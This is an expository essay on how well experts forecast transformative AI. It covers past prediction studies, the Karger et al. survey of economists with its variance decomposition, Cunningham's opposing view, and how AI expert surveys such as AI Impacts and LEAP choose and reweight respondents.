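Armstrong and Sotala also checked whether old AI predictions looked as poor as the theory implied. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint when the source gave a range.

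The predicted dates were scattered, and gaps of fifty years were common even between experts. Of the 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reported that, excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they looked much like the rest. The 2012 paper concluded that experts seemed to add nothing. But it rejected the common charge that they predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

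Armstrong and Sotala accept that their comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they took to mean "expert" had apparently recorded how each person reached the prediction. Experts who relied on unexplained judgement were put in one group, and experts who gave an argument were put in the other with most laypeople. Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both. Only about 10 of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but AI Impacts thought that this and other doubts about the labels made the result weak evidence about experts.

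When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, the groups looked quite different. The table combines medians from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* with percentages Armstrong calculated after learning of the error. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting AI in over 75 years |
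|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 2042 | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact figures matter less than the order. AGI researchers might give earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* favours another explanation, that people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts guessed that choosing forecasters from such a group could make the median date around two decades too early.

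Public forecasts are also biased by who speaks up. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains that someone who expects AI in the distant future may never mention it, and so never enter a database of public statements. Surveys should suffer less from this bias because they also ask people who would not have volunteered a date. The early evidence is consistent with this explanation. AI Impacts (2015) found that the six oldest predictions in the database were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (½ to the sixth power). In Michie's 1972 poll, by contrast, about two-thirds of the computer scientists expected adult human intelligence to take 50 years or more. Armstrong and colleagues cited that poll in a footnote acknowledging that experts who publish predictions may differ from the rest of their field.

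The resemblance between failed predictions and the others is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1990 that AI would take fifty years could not have failed by 2012, so the failed group must contain mostly short predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that if the failed group still resembles the full set, later forecasters must have made fewer long predictions than earlier ones. That would be unexpected if people had simply repeated the same mistake.

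The forecasts vary widely whichever of these labels the forecasters have. Dates that differ by decades can't all be nearly right, so many of the forecasters were badly wrong. The middle of the distribution could still be informative.

Armstrong and colleagues also examined some famous predictions individually. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who included the mathematicians John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, expected ten people to make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The group had long experience of turning complicated problems into working models or machines, and they divided the problem into sensible parts. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, predicted that the field's optimism would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. He was largely right, although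 he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limits.

Anyone judging by credentials and method at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group. Its members had plenty of feedback on their work in mathematics and early computing, but language turned out to be far harder. Dreyfus, an outsider, did better, but that doesn't show that outsiders usually do, since he might not be famous if he had been wrong.

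### Learning from the parts

Forecasters can get some feedback well before 2050 by predicting next year's benchmark scores or the price of computing power, and then checking. They can also predict how long a task AI will be able to complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Such questions repeat and have fairly clear answers within months. Armstrong and Sotala recommend this kind of practice, and think that experts who break the problem down and train on related tasks should do better.

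How much that practice helps with the larger question depends on how the two are connected. Suppose that AI will transform the economy once it can complete tasks of a certain length, and that the length it can manage keeps doubling at a steady rate. The time left is then

years left = doubling time × log₂(length needed ÷ length now)

Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one working day, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. If the economy changes once AI can do month-long tasks (20 working days), that is 4.3 doublings, or about two years, away. If the economy changes only once AI can do ten-year tasks (2,500 working days), that is 11.3 doublings, or between five and six years, away. The second requirement is 125 times the first, but the dates differ by only about three and a half years, so in this example someone who can forecast the trend can roughly predict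 when the economy will change without knowing which requirement is right.

But if the doubling time is two years, the same dates are about nine and 23 years away. Short-run feedback shows how fast the trend has moved and gives some warning if it slows, but it can't establish what length of task is needed, or whether task length is what matters at all. Slow adoption could also delay the effects even after AI can do every task in the test, as the case of radiology suggests.

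Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal in most professions. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced, even though both judgements use much of the same knowledge.

In 1999 Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues divided into 172 statements and gave to nine volunteers to judge. Of the statements they assessed, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true. Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific claims, but Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct. They took his higher count as a sign that he made poor use of feedback, and would trust his model of exponential trends in computing more than his personal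 judgement.

A good record of forecasting trends in computing and benchmarks is most useful for questions about AI capability a few years ahead, when the same trends are likely to matter. It is weaker evidence that someone can forecast adoption, which forecasters can practise separately by predicting how many people will use AI at work. A bad record may be more informative than a good one. If someone bases a date for AGI on these trends but keeps misjudging them a year ahead, others have good reason to doubt the date.

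## Which fields bear on transformative AI

A forecast of transformative AI draws on several fields, so anyone choosing forecasters has to decide which fields matter and how much weight to give each.

### Karnofsky's list of questions

In 2021 Karnofsky argued in *AI Timelines* that the arrival of transformative AI had no field of experts of its own. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then co-led, had divided the subject into smaller questions and published technical reports on many of them. Karnofsky matched each question with the fields it draws on:

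| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| Are AI systems becoming more capable? | AI, history of AI |
| How do AI models compare with human and animal brains? | AI, neuroscience |
| How do their abilities compare with those of animals? | AI, ethology (the study of animal behaviour) |
| Judging by past costs, how much would it cost to train a large system for a difficult task? | AI, curve-fitting |
| What should we expect if we know only how many years, researchers and dollars have gone into AI? | Philosophy, probability |
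| How likely is explosive economic growth this century? | Growth economics, economic history |
| How much did people overhype AI in the past? | History |

No job or credential covers the whole list. Open Philanthropy therefore asked specialists to review most of the reports, each in their own field. Economists, for example, reviewed the report on explosive growth, which means the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. Some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but Karnofsky knew of no case where a report contradicted a clear consensus. He then used his own judgement to combine the reports into one forecast.

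That step matters because the reports gave very different forecasts. One compared AI models with the human brain, projected the cost of training them, and estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Another used little more than how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in, and estimated 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky settled on about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, and took the low estimate mainly as a reason not to be too surprised if AI came soon. A philosopher of probability might have given that estimate more weight, and no field on the list trains people to decide how much it deserves.

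The list of questions also omits how fast firms will adopt AI, whether governments will restrict it, and how quickly anyone can build the power stations and data centres it needs. These omissions matter mainly for forecasts of AI's effects, such as Hinton's mistaken one about radiologists.

Karnofsky also doubted that the subject would suit a university department. He contrasted political scientists, who study how governments and voters affect each other, with election forecasters, who want to know who will win. He also contrasted economists with financial traders, and development economists with GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that help people most per dollar. In each pair, the academics try to explain how something works in general, and the others try to answer one practical question with whatever evidence they can find.

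GiveWell's work is the closest match to AI forecasting. Its researchers have to combine very different kinds of evidence and may never learn exactly how accurate they were, whereas election forecasters and traders soon find out whether they were right. Karnofsky mentions climate science as an academic field that does invest heavily in forecasting, so this kind of work can be done at universities. But climate scientists have a well-tested physical theory, which AI forecasters lack.

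### The field in 2026

Several organisations now work on these questions full time. Epoch AI collects data on AI models and uses it to make forecasts, METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and superforecasters. Some of this work combines fields that Karnofsky listed separately. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) describes Epoch AI's GATE model, in which growing computing power lets AI automate more tasks, and automation then speeds up economic growth.

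A subfield is also forming within economics. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, opens a volume on the subject from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's course, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, includes lectures on existential risk and AI governance, which few economics courses cover.

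Karnofsky's claim that no large, robust institutions work on the question is therefore weaker than in 2021, although most of the new organisations specialise in one part of the problem. The claim about credentials still holds, because people can make a career of AI forecasting but no degree or accepted test shows who is good at it. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) still wanted more forecasts of economic effects, more theory about AI capabilities and more ways to measure them.

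Many economists agree that their profession is behind. In July 2026, more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement warning that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy. Korinek, one of the organisers, told Fortune (2026) that "we are driving in the fog".

### A survey that separates AI from economics

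Karnofsky's list shows which fields are relevant but not how much each one matters. One way to find out is to ask people for economic forecasts under several assumptions about AI. If their forecasts still differ widely under the same assumption, they must disagree about something else, such as economics.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, mostly at think tanks. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues had contacted 4,866 experts, so the 121 in the final sample are a small and probably unusual minority. Only two of the economists came from the especially well-known group. The economists who took part were also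 younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent.

Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave the chance that each would be the best match for reality:

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
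| Moderate | It can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | They wash dishes as fast as people do | 47.4% |
| Rapid | It does better than any freelance software engineer | Projects that once took years take months or days | They can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe capability, not adoption. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation and social norms could delay its use. Respondents then forecast American economic growth, both with everything considered (the unconditional forecast) and on the assumption that each scenario came true. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy:

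| Group | Median chance of rapid scenario | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 19% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The unconditional forecasts are close to the recent growth rate of 2.4%. Most official and private forecasts for 2025–29 were around 2%, so these are not especially cautious. The economists' figures for the rapid scenario imply an economy 25% larger in 2050 than their unconditional forecasts do. But no group's median came near explosive growth, even on the assumption that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030.

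The economists most often explained this by pointing to slow adoption, as with electricity and other earlier technologies. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Demography, geopolitics and engineering are therefore relevant fields too, though Karnofsky's list leaves them out.

Forecasts differ more between individuals than between the two groups. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of economists forecast annual growth of between 3.0% and 4.5% for 2045–49, and the middle half of AI experts between 3.1% and 10.0%. Knowing only that a forecaster is an AI expert therefore isn't enough to tell whether they predict healthy growth or an economy that doubles every seven years.

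### How the variance decomposition works

Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from AI progress and how much from everything else. They measured the spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose we pick a forecaster *I* at random, then pick a scenario *R* using that person's probabilities. *R* is 1 for the rapid scenario and 0 for the slow and moderate ones, which Karger and colleagues combined. We then draw a growth rate *Y* from the person's forecast for that scenario. If we repeat this many times, the growth rates form a pooled distribution that reflects both how unsure forecasters are and how much they disagree.

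The law of total variance is a standard result that splits the variance of *Y* into two parts. With E for an average and V for a variance,

V[*Y*] = E[V[*Y* | *R*]] + V[E[*Y* | *R*]]

The term E[V[*Y* | *R*]] is the average spread of growth rates within a scenario, and V[E[*Y* | *R*]] is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates.

The same law then splits the spread within each scenario by forecaster:

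V[*Y* | *R*] = E[V[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*] + V[E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*]

The first term on the right is each person's own uncertainty about growth in that scenario, and the second is the disagreement between people's central forecasts.

The spread between scenarios also divides by forecaster. Let *D* be the gap between average growth in the rapid scenario and average growth in the combined slow and moderate one, and let *p* be a forecaster's probability of the rapid scenario. The general formula then simplifies to

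V[E[*Y* | *R*]] = *D*² × E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + *D*² × V[*p*]

The term with *p*(1 − *p*) is large when individuals are unsure which scenario will happen. The term with V[*p*] is large when they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

The full variance therefore has four components. To find out whether people disagree mainly about AI progress or about its effects, Karger and colleagues compare *D*² × V[*p*] with the disagreement about growth within scenarios. They leave out the two uncertainty components, which don't measure disagreement.

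### An example with two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters, whose standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) show how unsure they are:

| Forecaster | Scenario | Average growth | Standard deviation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 8.0% | 0.9 points | 40% |
| A | Slow or moderate | 2.0% | 0.6 points | 60% |
| B | Rapid | 6.0% | 0.9 points | 10% |
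| B | Slow or moderate | 2.4% | 0.6 points | 90% |

Overall, A expects growth of 4.4% and B expects 2.8%, mainly because A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely.

The average probability of the rapid scenario is 25%. If we draw many growth rates and keep only those from the rapid scenario, 80% of them will be A's, because A gives that scenario 40% and B only 10%. Average growth in the rapid scenario is therefore 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the combined slow and moderate scenario, 40% of the draws are A's and 60% are B's, so average growth is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap *D* is 5.36 percentage points.

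The four components are then:

- uncertainty within scenarios: 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47
- disagreement within scenarios: 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19, where 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances between A's and B's averages
- uncertainty about which scenario will happen: 5.36² × 0.165 = 4.74, where 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9
- disagreement about which scenario will happen: 5.36² × 0.0225 = 0.65, where 0.0225 is the variance of the probabilities 0.4 and 0.1

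They add up to about 6.05, and 89% of that comes from differences between the scenarios. Disagreement about AI progress is more than three times as large as disagreement about growth within the scenarios. If real forecasts looked like this, the best way to improve them would be to learn more about AI.

### What the real forecasts show

Real forecasts look very different. The table compares the example with the survey's forecasts for 2050, including those of labour force participation, the share of adults who have or are looking for work:

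| Share of variance | Example | Economists, growth | AI experts, growth | Economists, participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 7.8% | 75.3% | 65.1% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 3.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

About 95% of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts lies within scenarios. Disagreement within scenarios is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about how likely the rapid scenario is. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, not about how fast AI will progress.

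Three-quarters of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts comes from individual economists being unsure about growth even when they know the scenario. Most of the spread would therefore remain even if they all agreed on their central forecasts.

Another survey supports the main finding. LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the main sample's figure. Yet the median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5% in both samples. The median forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.0% in LEAP, slightly lower than the main sample's 3.3%. Economists can apparently be much more optimistic about AI without forecasting much higher growth.

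### Does economics matter more than AI progress?

The decomposition gives only limited support for consulting economists about growth in 2050 and worrying less about AI, partly because its scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the later growth forecasts are for 2045–49. Two economists might agree that progress will be slow until 2030, but one might expect AGI in 2035 and the other in 2070. Their growth forecasts could differ greatly for that reason alone, and the method would count the difference as disagreement within a scenario. This case is realistic, because the median answers in LEAP imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

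The AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation fit this explanation. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16% of the variance in their forecasts for 2030 and 62% for 2050, and most of the 2050 figure comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. Many of the experts probably expect important progress in AI after 2030 but disagree about how much, although different views of retirement or immigration could also explain the disagreement.

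The forecasts for 2025–29 show the same pattern, with 16.1% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts coming from disagreement within scenarios and 0.3% from disagreement about the scenario. But they don't solve the problem, because those five years end before the date the scenarios describe, so the economy would have had little time to respond. A cleaner test would be to describe AI in 2045 and ask for forecasts of growth over the following five years.

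Much of the disagreement also has little to do with highly capable AI. For growth, economists' disagreement within scenarios accounts for 19.4% of the variance: 12.4 points from the slow and moderate scenarios and 7.0 from the rapid one. For labour force participation, the corresponding figures are 32.2 and 7.4 points. In a slow scenario, economists may be disagreeing mostly about birth rates, trade and government debt, as they did before modern AI. They disagree more sharply in the rapid scenario, however, which accounts for over a third of the within-scenario disagreement about growth despite its low probability.

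Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI. An economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress count as agreeing, yet the middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%. Karger and colleagues had to combine the two scenarios because they had asked for a full range of growth rates only for the rapid scenario and the unconditional forecast. Combining them probably makes little difference to the result. Median growth for 2045–49 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.8% in the moderate one, and a gap that small could explain only about 3% of the variance even if every economist were certain of one or the other.

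The size of *D* matters more. It was 5.4 percentage points in the example, but the economists' results for 2045–49 imply only about 1.5. Both components of the variance between scenarios are multiplied by *D*², so a small *D* makes them small. Suppose the average probability of rapid progress and the scenarios' average growth rates stayed the same, but economists disagreed about AI as much as possible, with some certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen. Disagreement about AI progress would then make up all of the variance between scenarios, which would still be only 5.3% of the total.

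The 0.3% is therefore small mostly because economists expect even rapid AI progress to have a modest effect on growth, not because they agree about AI. That expectation is a belief about economics, so Karger and colleagues are right about what drives these forecasts. But if the belief is wrong, and rapid AI progress would raise growth by ten percentage points, the speed of that progress could matter more than anything else. The decomposition can't show whether the belief is wrong, because it is calculated from the economists' own opinions.

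Some features of the survey may have made *D* too small. Karger and colleagues capped growth rates at 10% in the pooled distributions so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance, although some experts had predicted much higher growth. They also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data that the survey displayed prominently. Respondents may also have pictured the same scenario differently. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, but Karger and colleagues think these departures were consistent enough not to affect the result much.

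### Cunningham's opposing view

Cunningham, an economist who works on AI, had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham compared 14 published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, which ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that by 2035 the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts would exceed ten years of current world output.

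The estimates assume very different kinds of AI. The lowest is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who started from existing estimates that AI can affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy. He assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh instead modelled an economy where AI can do every task within 20 years, and found that growth would reach about 18% a year. Acemoglu could accept the economics behind that result and still think that such AI won't arrive.

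A reader of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* similarly argued that most economists who dismiss the largest forecasts do so because they doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive in the next decade or so.

Some differences between the estimates are not about AI. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula as Acemoglu but read the evidence for each input differently, and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much. One input is the share of tasks that firms can profitably automate. That share depends on what AI can do and on wages, prices and the cost of reorganising work, so disagreement about it doesn't fall neatly within either computer science or economics.

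Published models also don't always give their authors' own forecasts. The 30% estimate comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect growth that high over the next ten years. Comparing models shows what different assumptions about AI imply, while the survey by Karger and colleagues shows what people expect. Cunningham's explanation of why the models differ and Karger and colleagues' explanation of why their respondents differ could therefore both be right.

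The two still conflict over what would happen if AI could do most human work. If Cunningham is right, economists who accept that assumption should roughly agree about the results. Yet the median economist forecast 3.5% growth in the rapid scenario, about a fifth of what Korinek and Suh's model gives for full automation. Part of the gap may exist because the scenario stops short of full automation. The rest could come from real disagreement about how much slow adoption, energy shortages and the few tasks still done by humans would limit growth.

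Economists may also not have fully imagined the scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything that people can. On reflection, Cunningham thought this might happen and would have enormous effects. If a specialist can overlook the question for that long, some of the survey's respondents may have overlooked it too, even in eight hours.

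*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, says the forecasts will eventually show whose predictions were most accurate. Growth figures alone won't settle the dispute with Cunningham. If growth stays near 2.5% because AI progress is slow, nobody will learn whether economists were right about the rapid scenario.

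## How surveys choose their experts

Every expert survey starts with a list of people to invite, called a sampling frame, and whoever draws it up decides what "expert" means. To compare economists with AI experts, Karger and colleagues put together a list of 4,866 people.

Suppose a survey's organisers want to hear from people who advance AI research. No register of such people exists, but the large machine-learning conferences publish papers with the authors' names and often their email addresses, so the organisers write to those authors. Their list then includes a student whose first paper came out last year but omits an engineer at a company that keeps its best work secret. It also omits nearly all economists and historians, however much they know about how technology spreads.

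### The main frames since 2012

According to Murphy and colleagues, most surveys of AI experts before LEAP drew their participants from conference proceedings. AI Impacts has done this since 2016, and Zhang and colleagues did it for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people who attended three AI conferences in 2018. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had combined four lists for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of US-based authors and presenters at AI conferences. Pew asked for their opinions about AI's effects over the next twenty years,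 not for forecasts that could be scored.

| Survey | Who qualified | Who was left out | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | The four groups above | Most working AI researchers | 170 of 549 | 31% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML | Researchers who published elsewhere or not at all | 352 of 1,634 | 21% |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | People at three AI conferences | Anyone who did not attend | – | – |
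| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | As in 2016 | 524 of 2,652 | 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | As in 2016 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and in one journal | Researchers who published in none of the six | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% |
| Pew, 2025 | US-based authors and presenters at AI conferences | Experts in other countries | 1,013 | – |

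AI Impacts surveyed a wider group of researchers in 2023 than before, which seems to have made little difference to the answers. Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but had not published the results by October 2025.

An overall response rate can hide large differences between groups. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the people from the AGI conferences answered, compared with 10% of the Greek association's members. As a result, the AGI group supplied 42% of the answers, though it had received only 20% of the invitations.

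### People who do not answer

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who were invited and did not. For an average, its size is

bias = (1 − response rate) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

Suppose that 15% of the invited researchers answer and expect HLMI in 25 years on average, while the other 85% would have said 35 years. The true average for everyone invited is 33.5 years, so the survey's average is 8.5 years too early. This bias doesn't depend on the number of respondents, so a larger survey can be just as biased. If the two groups hold the same views, there is no bias even at a very low response rate.

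A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 survey, suspected that the researchers who responded differed from those who didn't. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI's risks and may never have opened the survey.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50 each. Only 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. This last reason is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% of respondents finished.

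AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not answered. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and researchers whose first degree was from Asia at 84% of the average rate. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents. Because this group was underrepresented, the survey's date is probably slightly too late.

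The most convincing check uses the answers of respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. They are unlikely to have taken part because they were worried about AI, yet their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that worried people taking part did not skew the risk estimates. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because a researcher excited about fast progress might be keen to answer without ever having worried about extinction.

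Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that people with strong prior views did not dominate the sample. It also means most respondents had technical knowledge but, by their own account, limited familiarity with this question.

A 15% response rate is not especially low for a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26% and suggested that the rate would be around 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts also compares its survey with one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. At that rate, the result is off by 96% of any difference between those who answer and those who don't.

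### How LEAP built its panel

LEAP did not start with a list of authors. Murphy and colleagues wanted "prominent experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult" about AI. In Goldman's terms these are reputational experts, and the panel's later scores should help to show how many of them are accurate as well. Murphy and colleagues divided them into four communities, each with its own rules:

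- **Computer scientists.** The initial list had the 200 most-cited authors of AI papers published since 2012, another 100 chosen from people earlier in their careers, and the lead authors of highly rated papers at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The citation search covered 42 topics, including machine learning for finding minerals and for earthquake warnings.
- **Economists.** These were mainly much-cited authors on AI, technology or growth, who needed at least 400 citations or a post at one of the top 50 institutions. Members of a standing panel of leading American economists also qualified.
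- **Industry staff.** Some had contributed to models from about 20 leading AI developers. Others were technical staff, picked at random, at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- **Policy specialists.** Murphy and colleagues listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and picked up to five researchers at random from each.

People on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI were also eligible if they fitted one of the communities, and 12 joined.

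These lists did not produce enough volunteers, so Murphy and colleagues extended them. The table shows how many people were on the initial and extended lists and how many completed at least one survey:

| Community | Initial frame | Extended frame | Took part | Share of extended frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
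| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Industry staff were much the hardest to recruit. Superforecasters were much the easiest: LEAP invited 67 and ended up with 60.

Invited experts could also recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which should make it harder for one circle of friends to fill the panel. These recommendations led to 172 more invitations. A recommended person had to meet the rules for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations, or more than 300 for students and postgraduate researchers. The rules excluded only seven of those who enrolled. A self-taught forecaster with few publications would have struggled to qualify this way, but could still be invited for working at certain organisations. Murphy and colleagues invited research staff at Epoch AI, for instance, without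 counting them in the target population.

The expert panel had 339 members by the end of the third survey. Grouped by current job, 119 worked in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. About 1,400 members of the public also took part, most of whom were recruited because they had been especially engaged in the institute's earlier studies.

Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or about $167 a survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public earn $8 a survey. Accurate forecasts and well-explained ones can also win prizes. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so any difference between the two groups' forecasts may partly reflect effort.

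A standing panel has a great advantage over separate surveys because it can question the same people again. AI Impacts' combined date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, but mostly different people answered each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, repeated a question from its first survey in its eighth, published in June 2026, which it had not done before. But panels lose members, and the number of experts who completed a LEAP survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, then by 4% between the second and third. If the people who leave think differently from those who stay, the panel's average can move without anyone changing their mind.

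### Reweighting the answers

Murphy and colleagues compared the people who answered with the people invited. The two groups had similar experience and citations. But people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on risks from AI. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited and only 8% of those who answered.

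Pollsters usually correct such imbalances by raking. Each respondent starts with a weight of 1. The pollster adjusts the weights until the sample matches the frame on one characteristic, such as age, and then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the pollster repeats the process until the sample is close to the frame on every characteristic. LEAP rakes its experts on years of experience, age, gender, continent, education, employment at a top lab and ties to effective altruism. It also gives each of the four communities a quarter of the total weight.

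If ties to effective altruism were the only characteristic that mattered, one adjustment would be enough. The weight for each group is its share of the frame divided by its share of the respondents. The forecasts in the last column are invented:

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of frame | Weight | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 28% | 14% | 14 ÷ 28 = 0.50 | 40% |
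| No ties | 72% | 86% | 86 ÷ 72 = 1.19 | 20% |

The average forecast is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 20 = 25.6% without weights and 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 20 = 22.8% with them.

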